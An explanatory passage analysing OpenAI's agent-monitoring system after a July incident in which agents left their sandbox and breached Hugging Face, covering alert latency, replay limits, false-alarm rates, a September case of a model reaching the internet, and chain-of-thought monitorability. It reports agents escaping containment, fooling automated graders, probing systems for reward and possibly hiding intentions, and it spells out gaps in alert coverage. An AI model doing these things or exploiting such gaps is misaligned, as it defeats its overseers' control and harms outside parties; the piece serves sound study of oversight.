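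The review may still be the slowest part of the process. Suppose OpenAI reviews an agent every 30 minutes, an alert takes another 15 minutes, responders use their full 30 minutes and Control Room takes 35 seconds. An agent that misbehaved just after one review could continue for about 76 minutes. That would be quick enough to stop an attack that takes days, but to stop one that takes ten minutes, OpenAI would need an automatic pause or a safeguard that blocks the action in advance.

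### Would the new system have prevented the breach?

OpenAI said in August that its updated reasoning monitors would have alerted its security team in July, more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. In its October post, it reported that when it replayed the agents' recorded behaviour, its new system sent an alert about 30 minutes after the agents first left their sandbox and more than 30 hours before the breach.

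The replay is a useful test, since a system that missed the incident even after OpenAI had studied it would be a poor safeguard. But OpenAI expanded the system because of this incident and knew which behaviour had led to the breach, so the replay can't show how well the system would have done in July without that knowledge. The August report says that OpenAI's retrospective reviews became better at finding such behaviour "with the benefit of hindsight". Nobody outside the company has published a check of the replay's result.

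The recorded agents may also have been unusually easy to catch. OpenAI found little evidence that they tried to deceive human reviewers, although they did try to fool automated graders. A model that hid its actions from people could be harder to detect even if it did the same things.

Someone also has to be available to receive an early alert. In August, OpenAI described round-the-clock alerts for the most severe cases. By October, according to Diario TI, false alarms had led OpenAI to limit round-the-clock alerts to frontier training. Alerts about other monitored work went out during working hours, and those for internal Codex traffic were off.

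OpenAI dates the agents' escape to Thursday 9 July and the breach to the weekend that followed. If the October rules had applied and the alert had come on Thursday night, it might have gone unanswered until Friday morning, which would still have left about a day to act. If it had come on Friday night, it might have gone unanswered until Monday, after most of the damage was done.

OpenAI's post doesn't give detection or false alarm rates, so outsiders can't tell how much work the alerts create. Suppose the system sends 40 false critical alerts a day and detects one real incident a month. Responders would face about 1,200 false alerts for each real one. At 30 minutes each, they would spend 20 hours a day on false alarms, and they would have to pause a run whenever they couldn't decide in time. If the system sent one false alert a week, the same 30-minute rule would be easy to follow. (Both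 rates are invented.)

A real case from September is better evidence than the replay, because OpenAI couldn't have adjusted the system to fit it. Containment failed when a model in training found a way to reach the internet from an environment without authorised access. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, so people responded within minutes instead of weeks. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days.

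One success still can't establish the system's recall. A monitor that misses half of all incidents has a 50% chance of catching any given one, and OpenAI may not know about the incidents the monitor missed. The September case also happened during frontier training, the only work with alerts at all hours.

OpenAI tests its monitors on recorded incidents, simulated attacks and invented transcripts. Monitors based on GPT-5.6 Sol caught significantly more cases than those based on smaller related models, though OpenAI had written the monitoring instructions with Sol in mind. Sol was also one of the two models in the July incident, where it ran with reduced safeguards. Its involvement is a good reason to test whether it makes the same mistakes as the models it monitors, though it doesn't show that Sol would overlook another agent's misconduct.

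### How much a model's reasoning reveals

Several of these checks use the model's chain of thought. OpenAI defines monitorability as how reliably a monitor can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. Suppose an agent opens a file that contains the answers to its test. The monitor has clear evidence of cheating if the agent's reasoning includes "I can't solve this, so I'll copy the answer". But if the reasoning contains only "checking the project files", the monitor has to infer the agent's purpose from its next actions.

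To see how much this could matter, suppose a monitor catches 90% of misbehaving agents when their reasoning reveals what they are doing and 50% when it doesn't:

recall = 0.9 × share that reveal it + 0.5 × share that don't

If a monitor catches 90% of the misbehaving agents that reveal their misbehavior and 50% of those that don't, its recall depends on how many reveal it. When 80% do, recall is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 82%. If a newer model reveals it only 40% of the time, the same monitor's recall falls to 66%, so it misses 34% of cases instead of 18%.

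According to Diario TI, OpenAI says that advanced models, including GPT-6 Astra, have gained more control over what their chain of thought reveals. Innocent-looking reasoning from these models is therefore weaker evidence of innocent behaviour than it would be from a model without that control, though this doesn't prove that Astra hides its intentions in ordinary use.

Penalising a model for revealing misconduct in its reasoning can teach it to hide the misconduct (see the section on safe-completions). OpenAI therefore leaves the reward unchanged when a training sample sets off a misalignment monitor, and keeps the sample in training.

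With this approach, the model may still receive a reward for the misconduct itself. OpenAI found that the research model behind most of the July incident had sometimes earned rewards during training by probing systems outside its task, and that it did so more often as one of the training runs progressed. OpenAI is trying to discourage such behaviour with better training tasks and separate reward models for alignment. Those measures would have to catch the misconduct without putting pressure on the model's reasoning.

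Leaving misalignment flags out of the rewards for individual answers doesn't remove all the pressure towards models that are harder to monitor. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, from December 2026, says the company tracks these flags during training and uses them to help decide whether to continue or change a run. If it repeatedly abandons runs with many flags and continues those with few, it could gradually favour such models. The effect should be much weaker than that of a direct penalty, because OpenAI makes far fewer decisions about runs than about individual answers.

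OpenAI now treats people's ability to monitor its models as a possible limit on how capable those models should become. In December, Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared limits on capability that developers could exceed only after showing that they had adequate safeguards. They want the test for the first limit to focus on whether people can monitor the model, because OpenAI has found that monitoring gets harder as capability increases. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that the proposal leaves open how anyone would enforce the limits.
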